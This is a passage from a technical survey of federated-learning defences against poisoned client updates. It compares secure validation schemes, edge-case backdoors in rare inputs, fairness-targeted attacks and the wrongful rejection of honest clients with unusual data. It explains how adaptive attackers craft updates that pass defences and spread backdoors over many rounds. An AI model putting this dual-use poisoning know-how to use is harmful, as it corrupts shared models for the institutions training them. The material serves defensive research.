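A hostile client cannot misreport test results, because the nodes run the tests, and it cannot reconstruct anyone's data from updates, because it doesn't see them. But it can still choose which examples to supply. If it labels its 1s as 5s, an honest update that makes the model better at recognising 1s gets a lower score, while an accomplice's label-flipping update gets a higher one. A clinic with mislabelled scans can distort the scores in the same way by accident, and the nodes can't inspect the scans.

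The operator also has to set the bound $m$ accurately. If $m$ is 10 and 20 clients are hostile, the ranking removes only ten updates, so at least ten poisoned ones get through. If no clients are hostile, the ranking still removes ten honest updates out of 100, though FLShield would remove about half. Setting $m$ higher for safety makes the committees larger, so a round with 100 clients takes 2,100 tests when $m$ is 10 and 4,100 when it is 20.

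Nobody learns which updates failed. Lesaignoux and colleagues hide the same information in their protocol, partly because attackers could use it to design updates that barely pass. But the secrecy prevents the server from excluding a client that fails in every round, or from telling a clinic that something is wrong with its labels.

Unlike the schemes described so far, SLVR sends clients' examples off their machines, as shares. If two of the three nodes collude, they can read the examples directly instead of reconstructing them from an update. Even with honest nodes, every participant receives the new global model and may be able to infer something from it. *SLVR* treats that risk as outside its scope and suggests adding noise in future work.

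### Results under an adaptive attack

The main experiments had 100 clients with moderately uneven data, ten of them hostile. The datasets were MNIST, F-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The experiments compared SLVR with four rules that earlier secure systems can enforce. Three of these rules used 10,000 public examples to set their thresholds.

In the adaptive attack, the hostile clients knew the defence and designed their updates to do as much damage as possible while passing it. Against SLVR, they could also set their committee scores directly, to +1 for each other's updates and −1 for everyone else's. These scores help the attackers as much as possible, and no real validation data could produce them, because a score of +1 requires the current model to get every example wrong and a score of −1 requires it to get the same examples right. The table shows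 main accuracy after 500 rounds of this attack.

| Rule | MNIST | F-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit based on the median | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Size limit based on public data | 45.4% | 58.3% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Distance from an update trained on public data | 96.5% | 79.8% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| Similarity to the last global update | 86.3% | 71.4% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
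| SLVR, accuracy | 97.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| SLVR, probability scores | 97.0% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 73.5% |

The version in the last row scores the probabilities the model gives to its answers. *SLVR* reports an advantage of about 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10, though the advantage over the best rival is 44 points. On MNIST, the advantage is less than one point.

SLVR had little or no advantage against simpler attacks. All the rules reached between 77% and 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when hostile clients added noise, reversed their updates or flipped labels. On SVHN with added noise, accuracy was 86.8% with SLVR's accuracy test and 92.1% with the limit based on public data.

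SLVR also stayed accurate with 20 hostile clients, when a false score should survive the trimming fairly often. After 1,000 rounds of the adaptive attack, accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on MNIST. The size limit probably helped by restricting the effect of any accepted update. These experiments included no backdoor attacks and no rival rules that test accuracy on clients' data, so they cannot show whether SLVR beats FLShield or FedReview.

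### When clients' data change

A fixed set of test examples goes out of date when clients' data change, such as when a hospital starts treating a different population. SLVR's clients can supply a new sample in every round. In one experiment, 100 clients began with MNIST's handwritten digits, and at regular intervals another 20 of them switched to house numbers from SVHN. In a second experiment, 20 new clients with house numbers joined at each interval.

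The SVHN house numbers produced much larger updates than the handwritten digits. Both rules that used public MNIST images to limit the size or distance of updates rejected every update from an SVHN client. SLVR accepted enough of these updates for the global model to keep improving on both kinds of digit.

But the experimenters had switched off SLVR's own size limit. With the limit on, SLVR might have rejected many of the same updates, since the rival limit based on the median also performed poorly. An operator who expects such changes may have to loosen the size limit, which is the part of the defence that matters most in early rounds.

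The accuracy test may also explain only part of the result. If $m$ was 10, as in the main experiments, the ranking could reject only ten of the 100 updates, so at least ten of the first 20 SVHN clients would have passed whatever their scores. A committee of 21 would have had about four members with SVHN data, and their high scores for SVHN updates could easily have been among the five scores that the nodes dropped.

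### Minutes or hours for each update

*SLVR* gives timings for LeNet-5, a small digit recogniser with roughly 60,000 parameters, and ResNet-18, which has more than 11 million. All three nodes ran on one laptop, which simulated a fast local network and a slower long-distance one. The next table is for 20 clients who each supplied ten validation examples. Two of the clients were hostile.

| Step | LeNet-5, fast / slow network | LeNet-5, traffic | ResNet-18, fast / slow network | ResNet-18, traffic |
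|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size check | 1.8 s / 8.9 s | 84 MB | 6 min / 14 min | 9.6 GB |
| Accuracy test | 20 s / 175 s | 70 MB | 7 min / 58 min | 2.2 GB |
| Ranking | 2.7 s / 24 s | 0.7 MB | 2.7 s / 24 s | 0.7 MB |

The times reported for the accuracy test are probably for a single update. With ten clients instead of 20, the committee has three members instead of five, and the test took almost exactly three fifths as long. If the times covered all the clients' updates, halving the number of clients should have saved far more. If each time is for a single update, testing all 20 ResNet-18 updates one after another on the slower network would take about 19 hours.

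The robustness experiments had 100 clients and committees of 21. At the same speed, one round of those tests with ResNet-18 would take about 17 days on the slower network and two days on the faster one, so the experimenters almost certainly ran them without encryption. Running the tests in parallel on more machines could shorten this, and computing probability scores takes about half as long as computing accuracy. But the timings assume that the nodes follow the protocol. The security proof also covers nodes that deviate from it, though protecting against them would require a slower version.

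### Proving that an update is small

Checking only an update's size takes much less work, because the client can prove the size without other clients' data. In Lycklama and colleagues' system, the client sends a commitment to each parameter, a kind of sealed value that it cannot change later. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the sealed values meet a condition without revealing them. To limit an update's length, the client proves that the sum of its squared parameters is below a threshold. It must also prove that each parameter is small, because a large one could otherwise go unnoticed. In the two-digit arithmetic used above, for example, the square of 10 is 100, which counts as zero.

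If the limit applies to each parameter separately, the server can check a random sample of parameters, picked after the client has committed. If an attack needs at least 0.5% of the parameters to exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 would miss all the violations less than once in 100 million attempts, however large the model is.

For 48 clients and a network of 273,000 parameters, a round took 21 seconds with secure aggregation alone. Proofs of length would have raised this to about 2,250 seconds, or 208 with compressed updates. Sampled proofs for single parameters took 131 seconds. The bandwidth was 5 to 36 times that of secure aggregation alone.

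A size limit stops a backdoor attack that relies on a single inflated update, but it is less effective against an attacker who spreads the attack over many rounds. With a limit of 1.5 times the median update length, one hostile client that took part in every round taught a CIFAR-10 model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and the backdoor worked half the time after 500 rounds. Honest clients had no pictures of these planes, so their updates did little to correct the error. When the attacker chose a more common kind of image, green cars, the backdoor's success rate stayed below 10%. Lycklama and colleagues consider such a prolonged attack unlikely in large systems, because a server that picks clients at random from hundreds of thousands will rarely pick the same one again.

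*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows checks other than size. It can enforce any rule that depends only on the client's update and public values, such as similarity to an update trained on public examples. The clients verify one another's proofs using Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number as the value of a random curve at $x$ = 0. Suppose the curve is the line $7 + 4x$. The shares at $x$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 11, 15, 19 and 23. Any two of them determine the line and the secret 7, but one share alone reveals nothing about the secret (the real system does this with remainders modulo a large prime). If a hostile client returns 30 instead of 19, the other three points still lie on a line, so the server can ignore the false one. SLVR's guarantee is weaker. Its result is correct if the computation finishes, but a hostile node may be able to stop it from finishing.

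A round on MNIST with 100 clients, ten of them hostile, took 2.4 seconds. The system requires that fewer than a third of the clients be hostile.

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues) instead divides trust between two servers, which also lets it enforce a size limit efficiently. Lycklama and colleagues report that companies have struggled to set up servers they can trust not to collude, even when an outside non-profit runs one. Setting up SLVR's nodes presents the same difficulty.

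None of these three systems can test A's update on B's private images. A can prove facts about its own update, but not how it performs on images A has never seen. That requires a joint computation on A's secret update and B's secret images, and SLVR must then rank all the clients' hidden results.

### Cheaper ways to check hidden updates

Recent work reduces the overhead mostly by avoiding this joint computation. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) has each client prove that its model is close to a reference model in distance and direction. The server must train the reference model on its own clean data, which is also the main difficulty with FLTrust. *Armadillo* (2025) makes proofs about hidden updates more efficient by keeping most of the clients' cryptographic work linear, and it can finish a round even when some clients try to disrupt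 it. It checks that updates satisfy set rules but does not test accuracy.

In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients test only the combined model, so ordinary secure aggregation is enough. They report their losses to the server, which raises or lowers the reputation of every client that took part in the previous round. The server then picks the clients with the best reputations to train. This takes very little computation, but the server must again rely on reports from clients, and an honest client can lose reputation because of others in its round.

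Xhemrishi and colleagues found a better way to trace such group results to individual clients. They compared the performance of overlapping groups within and between rounds, and added or deducted points for every member of a group depending on the result. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data with five hostile clients out of 15, their method reached an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.50 for their multi-round group testing. The server still needs its own test dataset.

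Lesaignoux and colleagues deal with a dishonest server instead. Their server reads every update, excludes those that point in an unusual direction, and publishes a proof that it followed the rule. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the updates, and at the scale they tested this took minutes.

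## What tests on honest clients' data cannot detect

SLVR stops evaluators from misreporting their results, and FLShield screens out many false reports. But even an honestly reported test measures how the model behaves only on the examples the evaluators have. A poisoned update can pass if its damage appears only on other inputs, or if the damage is too small to distinguish from chance.

### One trigger in 10,000 inputs

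Suppose that one ordinary input in 10,000 triggers a backdoor, and that three evaluators with 600 examples each test the poisoned model. The chance that at least one of their 1,800 examples is a trigger is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1800} \approx 0.16$$

Raising this to 95% would take about 30,000 examples, or 50 evaluators.

An evaluator whose data includes an example with the trigger will probably still not notice the backdoor. One extra error in 600 examples lowers the measured accuracy by 0.17 percentage points. If the model is right 90% of the time, the standard error of that measurement is 1.2 points, about seven times as large.

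Comparing two models on the same examples reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Suppose a round of honest training corrects the model's answers on 1.5% of the examples and makes them wrong on another 1.5%. The difference between the two accuracies then has a standard error of 0.7 points, which is still four times the effect of the trigger.

The triggers may also be concentrated among a few clients. If 100 clients have 600 examples each, there are about six triggers in total. If all six belong to one client, perhaps someone who photographs aircraft, a random draw of three evaluators has only a 3% chance of including that client. The server in the 2019 scheme can look for clients that hold a rare class, but no server can do this for an unknown trigger.

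### Small harms over many rounds

The same noise can hide a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose poisoned updates lower the global model's accuracy by 0.3 points per round, and an evaluator flags any drop of more than two points. With a standard error of 0.7 points, the evaluator flags about 0.8% of poisoned rounds and 0.2% of clean ones. Over 30 poisoned rounds, the model loses nine points of accuracy.

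A stricter limit doesn't help much. If the evaluator objected to any drop of more than 0.3 points, it would catch half the poisoned rounds but also reject a third of the clean ones. The evaluators would need about 30,000 examples between them for a 0.3-point drop to equal three standard errors.

Comparing the new model with one from 20 rounds earlier would make the attack easier to detect, since the loss would by then have grown to six points. BaFFLe's evaluators receive a history of about that length, but they check whether the latest change is unusual compared with earlier changes, so a steady decline could come to look normal. Early in training, even a comparison with an old model may miss the attack. If honest updates add 0.5 points per round and the attack removes 0.3, the model still improves by 0.2 points per round.

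Honest training also repairs some of the damage from an attack. If each round of honest updates repairs a fifth of the accumulated damage, an attack that does 0.3 points of damage per round levels off at a total loss of 1.5 points. But honest clients can only repair damage on the kinds of input they have, so small changes can keep adding up on an input that none of them has.

### Backdoors in rare inputs

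Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues studied such backdoors in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) and called them edge-case backdoors. The triggers are natural inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely or never appear in the training and test data. In their experiments, one backdoored model labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, another labelled sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones, and a third labelled tweets praising the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

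A set of examples is a $p$-edge-case set if every input $x$ in it has probability $P(x) \le p$, for some small $p$ above zero. This limits the probability of each input, but an evaluator's chance of holding a trigger depends on the total probability of the set, which the definition does not limit. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Attack of the Tails* (2020) also found the definition loose, because almost any images from outside a dataset would count as rare.

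The attacks worked when only 0.5% to 1% of clients were hostile, which is one or two of the 200 clients in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Backdooring the model took longer when hostile clients took part less often, but it still worked if training went on long enough. The attack was weaker when honest clients had some of the same rare inputs with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when they had half of them.

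Wang and colleagues tested their attacks against limits on update size, added noise, Krum and a variant of it, and a geometric median. In the experiments with planes and tweets, an attacker that could only change its own data failed against Krum, but one that could write its update directly got past all of the defences. None of these defences tests updates on clients' data, and they do not claim that their attacks would defeat every defence.

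### Why nobody can certify a model as clean

*Attack of the Tails* also proves that checking a finished model for backdoors is NP-hard. Suppose a defender has the network $f$ and a function $g$ that gives the correct answer for every input, and wants to know whether $f$ and $g$ differ on any input. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can answer this for every network in time polynomial in the network's size.

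The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. A 3-SAT problem has $m$ conditions, each of which offers three options, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The task is to find out whether any choice of true and false values satisfies all the conditions. The network represents each variable $k$ by an input $x_k$ between 0 and 1. The option "$k$ is true" contributes $\max(0, 2x_k - 1)$ and the option "$k$ is false" contributes $\max(0, 1 - 2x_k)$. Adding up the three contributions for condition $i$ and capping the sum at 1 gives $c_i(x)$, and the network's output is

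$$f(x) = \max\!\left(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i(x) - m + 1\right)$$

With four conditions, an input that satisfies all four gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, and one that satisfies only three gives 0. If $g$ is zero everywhere, $f$ differs from $g$ on some input exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Anyone who could always tell whether such a network has a "backdoor" could therefore solve 3-SAT.

This worst-case result shows that some networks built for the proof are hard to check, but a network trained on photographs may be easier. Any difference counts as a backdoor, even on an input that nobody would ever send. The proof also assumes that the defender has a function that gives the correct answer for every input, an advantage no real evaluator has. It covers only inspection of the finished model, whereas a server in federated learning can also compare the updates that produced it.

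According to a second proposition, a backdoor can occupy so small a fraction of possible inputs that a gradient-based search will almost certainly miss it. The proof assumes that inputs are spread evenly over all possible values, which is not true of photographs, and a reviewer questioned this assumption. The printed example also contains a mistake, because its backdoor covers all inputs whose average value is at least 1/2, which is half of them. Raising the threshold to 3/4 fixes the argument, because the backdoor then covers fewer than four in a million inputs when each input has 100 values.

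The theorem most relevant to client-side testing concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. If changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ can make a network misclassify $r$ rare inputs, then changing one layer's weights $W$ to some $W'$ can make it misclassify the unaltered rare inputs, with

$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{r}}{\rho}$$

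Here $\rho$ measures how much the layer's responses to the examples differ from one another. The altered network gives exactly the same output as the original on a chosen set of ordinary examples. If the evaluators' examples were all in that set, the accuracy and loss they measure would not change.

The theorem requires the layer's responses to all the examples to be linearly independent, so the layer must have at least as many neurons as there are examples. A layer of 2,000 neurons could meet this requirement for the 1,800 examples of three evaluators, but not for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A reviewer added that responses in real networks are usually highly correlated, which would make $\rho$ close to zero and the limit meaningless. An attacker would also need the evaluators' examples to construct such a change, and doesn't have them.

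### Traces on ordinary data

Evaluators who lack those examples may still be able to find traces of an attack. Kabir and colleagues argue that an update trained to include a backdoor always improves the model less on ordinary inputs, because every poisoned example in a training batch takes the place of a clean one.

An evaluator can detect such a trace without having any triggers. Suppose a poisoned model's loss on airplanes rises by 0.02 on average, and the changes for individual pictures have a standard deviation of 0.1. If one evaluator has 30 airplane pictures, its average has a standard error of 0.018, so the rise could easily be chance. Averaging across ten such evaluators reduces the standard error to 0.006, and the rise becomes clear.

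FLShield did very well against rare-input backdoors in the one test that Kabir and colleagues report, using CIFAR-10 and the Southwest Airlines planes. They also tried a backdoor that makes the model label green cars as birds. The table gives the percentage of triggers that the final model misclassified as the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Southwest planes | Green cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.71% | 100% |
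| FLShield, its two versions | 9.18% and 7.65% | 0% and 0% |
| Perfect removal of poisoned updates | 8.67% | 0% |

The model mistook some of the planes for trucks even when every poisoned update was removed, so the backdoor had no measurable effect with either version of FLShield. The differences between 7.65%, 8.67% and 9.18% are too small to be meaningful. Kabir and colleagues followed the setup of *Attack of the Tails*, which has 196 test images of these planes, and on that set the figures correspond to 15, 17 and 18 images.

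This is good evidence that a loss test can stop a backdoor whose triggers the evaluators probably don't have, but it may not hold for an attacker with few clients. Kabir and colleagues made 40% of the clients hostile by default, whereas Wang and colleagues needed no more than 1%. FLShield tests each update after blending it with similar ones, and a lone poisoned update has only honest ones to blend with. In the version with one blend per client, the poisoned update makes up a quarter of its blend, so a trace of 0.02 would shrink to about 0.005, less than the standard error with ten evaluators.

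The server would still discard this update about half the time, because FLShield keeps only the top half of the blends. That might only slow the attacker down, since rare-input backdoors also succeeded when hostile clients took part infrequently.

The evidence for the traces comes from an experiment by Kabir and colleagues, who measured how loss changes with the number of poisoned examples. They used artificial patterns added to images rather than natural rare inputs, and a model may need to change less to mislabel a few unusual planes than to respond to a pattern on any picture. Their attackers also followed a method designed to get past limits on the size and distance of updates, so the experiment does not show what happens when an attacker tries to keep the loss low in every class.

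One dataset and two natural triggers provide too little evidence about backdoors to support Kabir and colleagues' conclusion that testing updates is the only reliable defence against poisoning. This problem is common in the field. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six recurring weaknesses in how researchers test them. It also re-examined three representative defences and found that these weaknesses had led to wrong conclusions about robustness.

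### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Few recent attack papers test defences that use clients' data. The clearest exception is the 2025 study by Ye and colleagues, in which FLShield failed on strongly non-IID data. The study's backdoor used an artificial pattern, so it doesn't show how well FLShield would defend against backdoors that use rare natural inputs on such data.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, tested an untargeted attack in which the hostile clients never communicate. With 20% of the clients hostile, the attack defeated eight of nine defences. On CIFAR-10, the global model lost 68 percentage points of accuracy under FLAME but only nine under FLTrust, the one defence that withstood the attack and the only one with trusted data on the server. None of the nine defences evaluates updates on clients' data. Such an evaluation should have a good chance of detecting this attack,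 since a 68-point loss is noticeable without rare examples, but they did not test this.

Some attackers behave honestly in certain rounds to earn trust, then send poisoned updates in others. In reviewing earlier work, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assert in *EnCAgg* that defences such as FLShield degrade severely under this strategy. There is reason to doubt this for FLShield. They group it with methods that use clean data held by the server, but it uses clients' data. It also tests updates afresh each round, so an attacker gains nothing from past good behaviour. The strategy is more dangerous for schemes that keep reputations, such as AntiFLipper. It could still hurt FLShield if the hostile clients attacking in the same round outnumbered the honest ones.

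### Harm to one group that an average hides

Evaluators can also miss harm on inputs they have in large numbers if their score averages over groups that the update affects differently. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have a disease, and a model detects it in 70% of each group. A poisoned update raises this to 90% in one group and lowers it to 50% in the other. The model still detects the disease in 70% of these patients overall, so even a separate accuracy score for each class would not reveal the harm.

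*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of damage on two standard datasets. COMPAS is used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and its groups are defined by race. Adult is used to predict income, and its groups are men and women. Twenty of 100 clients trained in each round. A fifth of them were hostile and falsified the race or sex recorded in their training data.

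The measure of unfairness is the gap between the groups' true-positive rates. If $a$ is the group, $y$ the correct answer and $\hat y$ the model's prediction, the gap is

$$\left|\Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid a = 0,\, y = 1) - \Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid a = 1,\, y = 1)\right|$$

The table shows the effect on plain averaging.

| Dataset and division | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Gap, no attack | Gap, attacked |
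|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, IID | 65.55% | 65.01% | 0.118 | 0.193 |
| COMPAS, non-IID | 65.50% | 64.87% | 0.152 | 0.409 |
| Adult, IID | 83.05% | 81.76% | 0.018 | 0.216 |
| Adult, non-IID | 82.23% | 81.51% | 0.055 | 0.082 |

The damage varied a lot, but accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. The standard error of accuracy on 600 examples is about 1.5 points for Adult and 1.9 for COMPAS, so an evaluator could not reliably detect the total drop over all of training, let alone the drop in one round.

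Li and colleagues did not test a defence that uses clients' data. In the closest defence they tested, the server scores clients' models on its own data. With this defence, the gap on IID COMPAS data grew from 0.112 to 0.186 under attack, while accuracy fell by less than a point. On non-IID data, the gap was already 0.210 without an attack and did not grow under attack.

GuardFed measures the gap directly. The server keeps 1% of the original data, with each person's race or sex recorded, and adds synthetic records to bring the total to 5%. It lowers a client's trust score if the client's model has a large gap on these data or if the client's update points away from an update that the server has trained to be fair. Under the same attack, the gap was 0.004 on COMPAS with either division of the data, and accuracy stayed above 65%. The operator has to choose how heavily to penalise unfairness,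 and the model collapsed under one combined attack when the penalty was very strong.

Clients could also measure the gap, so the server wouldn't need to hold any data. If a group makes up 10% of an evaluator's 600 examples, a 30-point fall in that group's accuracy lowers the overall score by only three points. The fall is obvious when accuracy is measured on the group's 60 examples alone, where the standard error is about four points. The evaluator would need a record of each person's group, and a hostile evaluator could falsify it.

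The operator also has to decide beforehand which groups to compare. GuardFed covers one attribute with two values. Five such attributes define 32 combined groups, which leaves an evaluator with about 19 examples of each if the groups are equally common. The standard error for one group is then about seven points, and many smaller harms would again be indistinguishable from chance variation.

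## Honest clients with unusual data

Testing on other clients' data can also cause the opposite error, in which the server rejects an honest update. When an update improves the model on kinds of examples that an evaluating client lacks, that client's test misses the improvement but still detects any slight drop in performance on the client's own data.

### A class that only one client holds

Suppose ten clients, A to J, have datasets of equal size. All ten clients have examples of nine common classes. Half of J's examples belong to a tenth class that no other client has. The global model gets 90% of each common class right and none of the tenth. J's update raises accuracy on the tenth class to 80% but lowers it to 88% on each of the others. The table shows how the update scores on different test data.

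| Test data | Share of the tenth class | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine clients' | 0% | −2.0 points |
| All ten clients', pooled | 5% | +2.1 points |
| Class-balanced | 10% | +6.2 points |
| J's own | 50% | +39.0 points |

If an ordinary update adds about 0.3 points, J's update is the worst of the ten on the other clients' data but the best on the rest.

Adding J's own result helps only if the server pools or averages the results. The median of the ten clients' scores is still −2, and a vote still goes nine to one against J. Most schemes also don't let clients test their own updates, because a hostile client would give its own update a high score.

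Shrestha and Joshi point out that requiring every update to maintain accuracy is too strict for non-IID data. Their server instead measures how far an update's score is from the median, relative to the typical spread. This helps if most clients are unusual, since most updates then lower accuracy a little. It would not help J if the test data lacked the tenth class. If the other nine updates raise accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points, J's score is about ten times the typical spread below the median, and J's update gets the lowest possible weight.

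If the server tolerated a slight loss on ordinary images in order to accept J's update, it would also let in attackers. J's update and a rare-input backdoor both teach the model about images that no evaluator has, so the evaluators can't tell which client's labels are correct.

### Why the class stays unlearned

If the server rejects J's update, the global model still gets every example of the tenth class wrong in the next round. J then sends a similar update, which gets a similar score. Meanwhile, the other nine clients train the model on data that has no examples of that class.

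As a rough illustration, suppose that J's update at full weight would teach the model everything it needs about the class, and that in each round the other updates erase 5% of what it has learned about the class. If J's aggregation weight is $a$, the model's progress settles at $a/(a + 0.05)$. With an equal share of 0.1, that is 67%. If the server rejects J in nine rounds out of ten, J's average weight is 0.01 and progress settles at about 17%. The model's accuracy on the class may then be zero, because the model predicts a class only when that class has the highest score.

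Even equal weights may not protect clients with unusual data. In *FedRAW*, Bajpai, Saxena and colleagues (2026) studied a server that combines updates as they arrive instead of waiting for all clients. On handwritten characters, accuracy on labels held by few clients fell to 16.9%, and to 2.3% when those clients were also slow. Overall accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%, so an operator watching only that figure would have missed the failure.

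*Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of weighting five clients when some held rare classes. The table shows accuracy on the rare classes.

| Basis for the weights | F-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 81.8% | 40.0% |
| Accuracy on validation data | 83.0% | 44.7% |
| Similarity to the average update | 0% | 0% |
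| Evidence for each class | 90.8% | 61.2% |

Weighting clients by similarity to the average eliminated the rare classes. Weighting them by validation did slightly better than equal weights on average, but its CIFAR-10 result had a standard deviation of 18 points over three runs.

The method in the last row needs no test data. The server feeds random noise into each client's model and adjusts the noise to maximize the model's output for one class. A high maximum suggests that the client has trained on that class. The server divides the credit for each class among the clients, so the only client with a class gets nearly all the credit for it. But Ukaye and colleagues assume that no client is trying to corrupt the model. An attacker could probably increase its weight by sending a model that responds strongly to a rare class.

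Class-balanced test data don't always protect a sole holder either. In the example, J's balanced score is positive only if its update lowers accuracy on each common class by less than about 8.9 points. An update from a client that has only the tenth class may easily exceed that limit, because training on a single class makes the model predict that class too often.

*Is Shapley Value fair?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem with the Shapley value, which averages a client's effect on the loss over all combinations of the other clients. The paper finds that this measure undervalues sole holders early in training, even when the test data resemble everyone's data combined. Its printed proof is unconvincing because it defines influence so that a helpful client gets a negative number, then treats a lower number as a smaller contribution. The paper also reports the effect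 in simulations, which are better evidence.

### How often servers reject honest minorities

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured wrongful rejection directly. They studied training that multiplies each update by the client's loss, which gives more influence to clients the model serves badly. Each attacked round had ten honest clients and four hostile ones. The table gives the range across four datasets. "High-loss" means the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss.

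| Basis for rejection | High-loss honest updates rejected | The same, under the worst attack | Hostile updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the update (H-nobs) | 22–36% | 70–92% | 61–69% |
| Fit to a mixture of classes (BOBA) | 0–6% | 0–22% | 14–37% |
| FUSE | 0–10% | 0–68% | 86–99.8% |

The length test often rejects the clients that the training is supposed to help, because their updates are longer by design. BOBA avoids this mainly because it rejects few clients overall.

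FUSE does better in both respects by using 20 labelled examples of each class on the server. It uses these to calculate the direction in which each class would move the model. It first rejects updates that are far too large, then those that fit no mixture of these directions. A client with only the tenth class would pass if the server has examples of that class. However, an attacker who designed updates to fit such a mixture reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%.

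Overestimating the number of attackers also hurts honest clients. When FUSE's server was set to expect four hostile clients and there were none, it filled its quota of rejections with honest ones, as FLShield and SLVR would. In the worst case, FUSE kept 61% of the intended fairness weighting, down from 84%, although accuracy hardly changed.

*TRIP-Shapley* (2025) reports that a filter for inaccurate models, with a threshold of zero, flagged 62.1% of them on non-IID data without any attack, but it does not report how many honest models the filter replaced. In a test with 25 honest clients, the scores that different recipients gave the same client varied nearly five times as much on non-IID data as on IID data, even though they all used the same test set. This disagreement makes false reports harder to identify as outliers. *SMTFL* (2025) found that its server misclassified more honest clients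 as malicious when their data were highly imbalanced.

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) used 54,214 training runs on medical datasets to test rules that compare client updates with one another. These rules gave less influence to whichever institution sent the most unusual updates. On heart-disease data that was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 6% of the data, but on two other datasets it tended to be larger institutions.

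Privacy noise can make the problem worse by scattering the updates of honest minorities. In the experiments in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026), detection of rare network attacks worsened sharply when 20% to 40% of clients were hostile. The paper attributes this to a combination of noise, robust aggregation and class imbalance, but limits the finding to the configuration it tested.

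### Choosing evaluators by class

One remedy is for clients that hold the same classes to test the update, as in the 2019 scheme. If client I also had the tenth class, it could confirm client J's 80-point gain. But the scheme needs several clients that hold each class, and Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that they exist. If only I and J held the tenth class, client I would be the only one testing J's update on that class, even if it were hostile.

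Even if client I were honest, it could do little to help client J in the 2019 scheme. Evaluators can't report that a class got much better, so J's gain can't offset a complaint about another class. If the server tested J's update only on the tenth class, J would be safe from complaints about the other classes, but so would an attacker that claimed to hold a rare class and damaged all the others.

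The list of classes that a hospital sends the server could also reveal which diseases its patients have. The server can limit this disclosure by not sharing the list.

Bajpai and colleagues use such information to set weights directly, without testing updates. A client's rarity score is

$$S_i = \sum_l \frac{f_{il}}{h_l}$$

where $f_{il}$ is the share of client $i$'s data in class $l$ and $h_l$ is the number of clients that hold the class. In the example, J scores 0.55 and the others 0.1 each, so J's aggregation weight rises from 0.1 to 0.38. But if a hostile client took J's place and claimed to hold nothing but a class that nobody else has, it would get half the total weight. The method protects rare classes only if clients describe their data truthfully.

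### FedVal: rewarding what the other updates lack

A server with its own test data can check whether an update really improves a rare class. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, use a small, class-balanced set for this. The server measures the loss $L_{k,i}$ of client $i$'s model on each class $k$. Let $\bar L_k$ be the clients' average loss on that class, $\bar L$ their average over all classes and $D_k$ the mean absolute deviation of their losses on class $k$. The client's score is

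$$S_i = \sum_k \left[\max\!\left(1, \left(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\right)^{s_2}\right) \frac{s_1(\bar L_k - L_{k,i})}{D_k} + C s_1\right]$$

The server sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total to get the aggregation weights. The fraction with $D_k$ rewards a model that beats the average on a class. The factor with $s_2$ increases that reward when the clients' models as a whole do badly on the class. The constant $C$ gives average clients a baseline score, so they keep some weight.

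In the experiments, $s_1$ and $C$ were both 3, and the sum had a similar term for the overall loss, with $s_1 = 5$ in that term. The server starts $s_2$ at 3. In each round, it tries the current value and values 0.5 and 5 higher and lower, and keeps the one that gives the new global model the lowest loss.

The choice of $s_2$ can determine how J's update is treated. Suppose J's model has a loss of 0.36 on each common class and 0.5 on the tenth, while the other nine models each have losses of 0.30 and 5.0, respectively.

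| $s_2$ | J's aggregation weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 100% |

At the starting value, J's update alone would determine the new global model. That is reasonable if J is honest, since its model is much better overall. Once the global model has learned the tenth class, J's bonus shrinks. But a hostile client with real examples of that class could get the same weight and add a backdoor, and the other nine updates would not dilute it.

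In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. Accuracy on those classes stayed near zero with most methods, including plain averaging, but models trained with FedVal learned them. Removing the 40% of updates with the highest loss on the server's data also helped somewhat, probably because some of those updates came from clients without the two classes.

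Lower-case letters are less common than digits in FEMNIST, and accuracy on them rose from 32% with plain averaging to 53%. On US census data, Valadi and colleagues added a term for each demographic group's recall, and recall for underrepresented groups rose from 19% to 50%.

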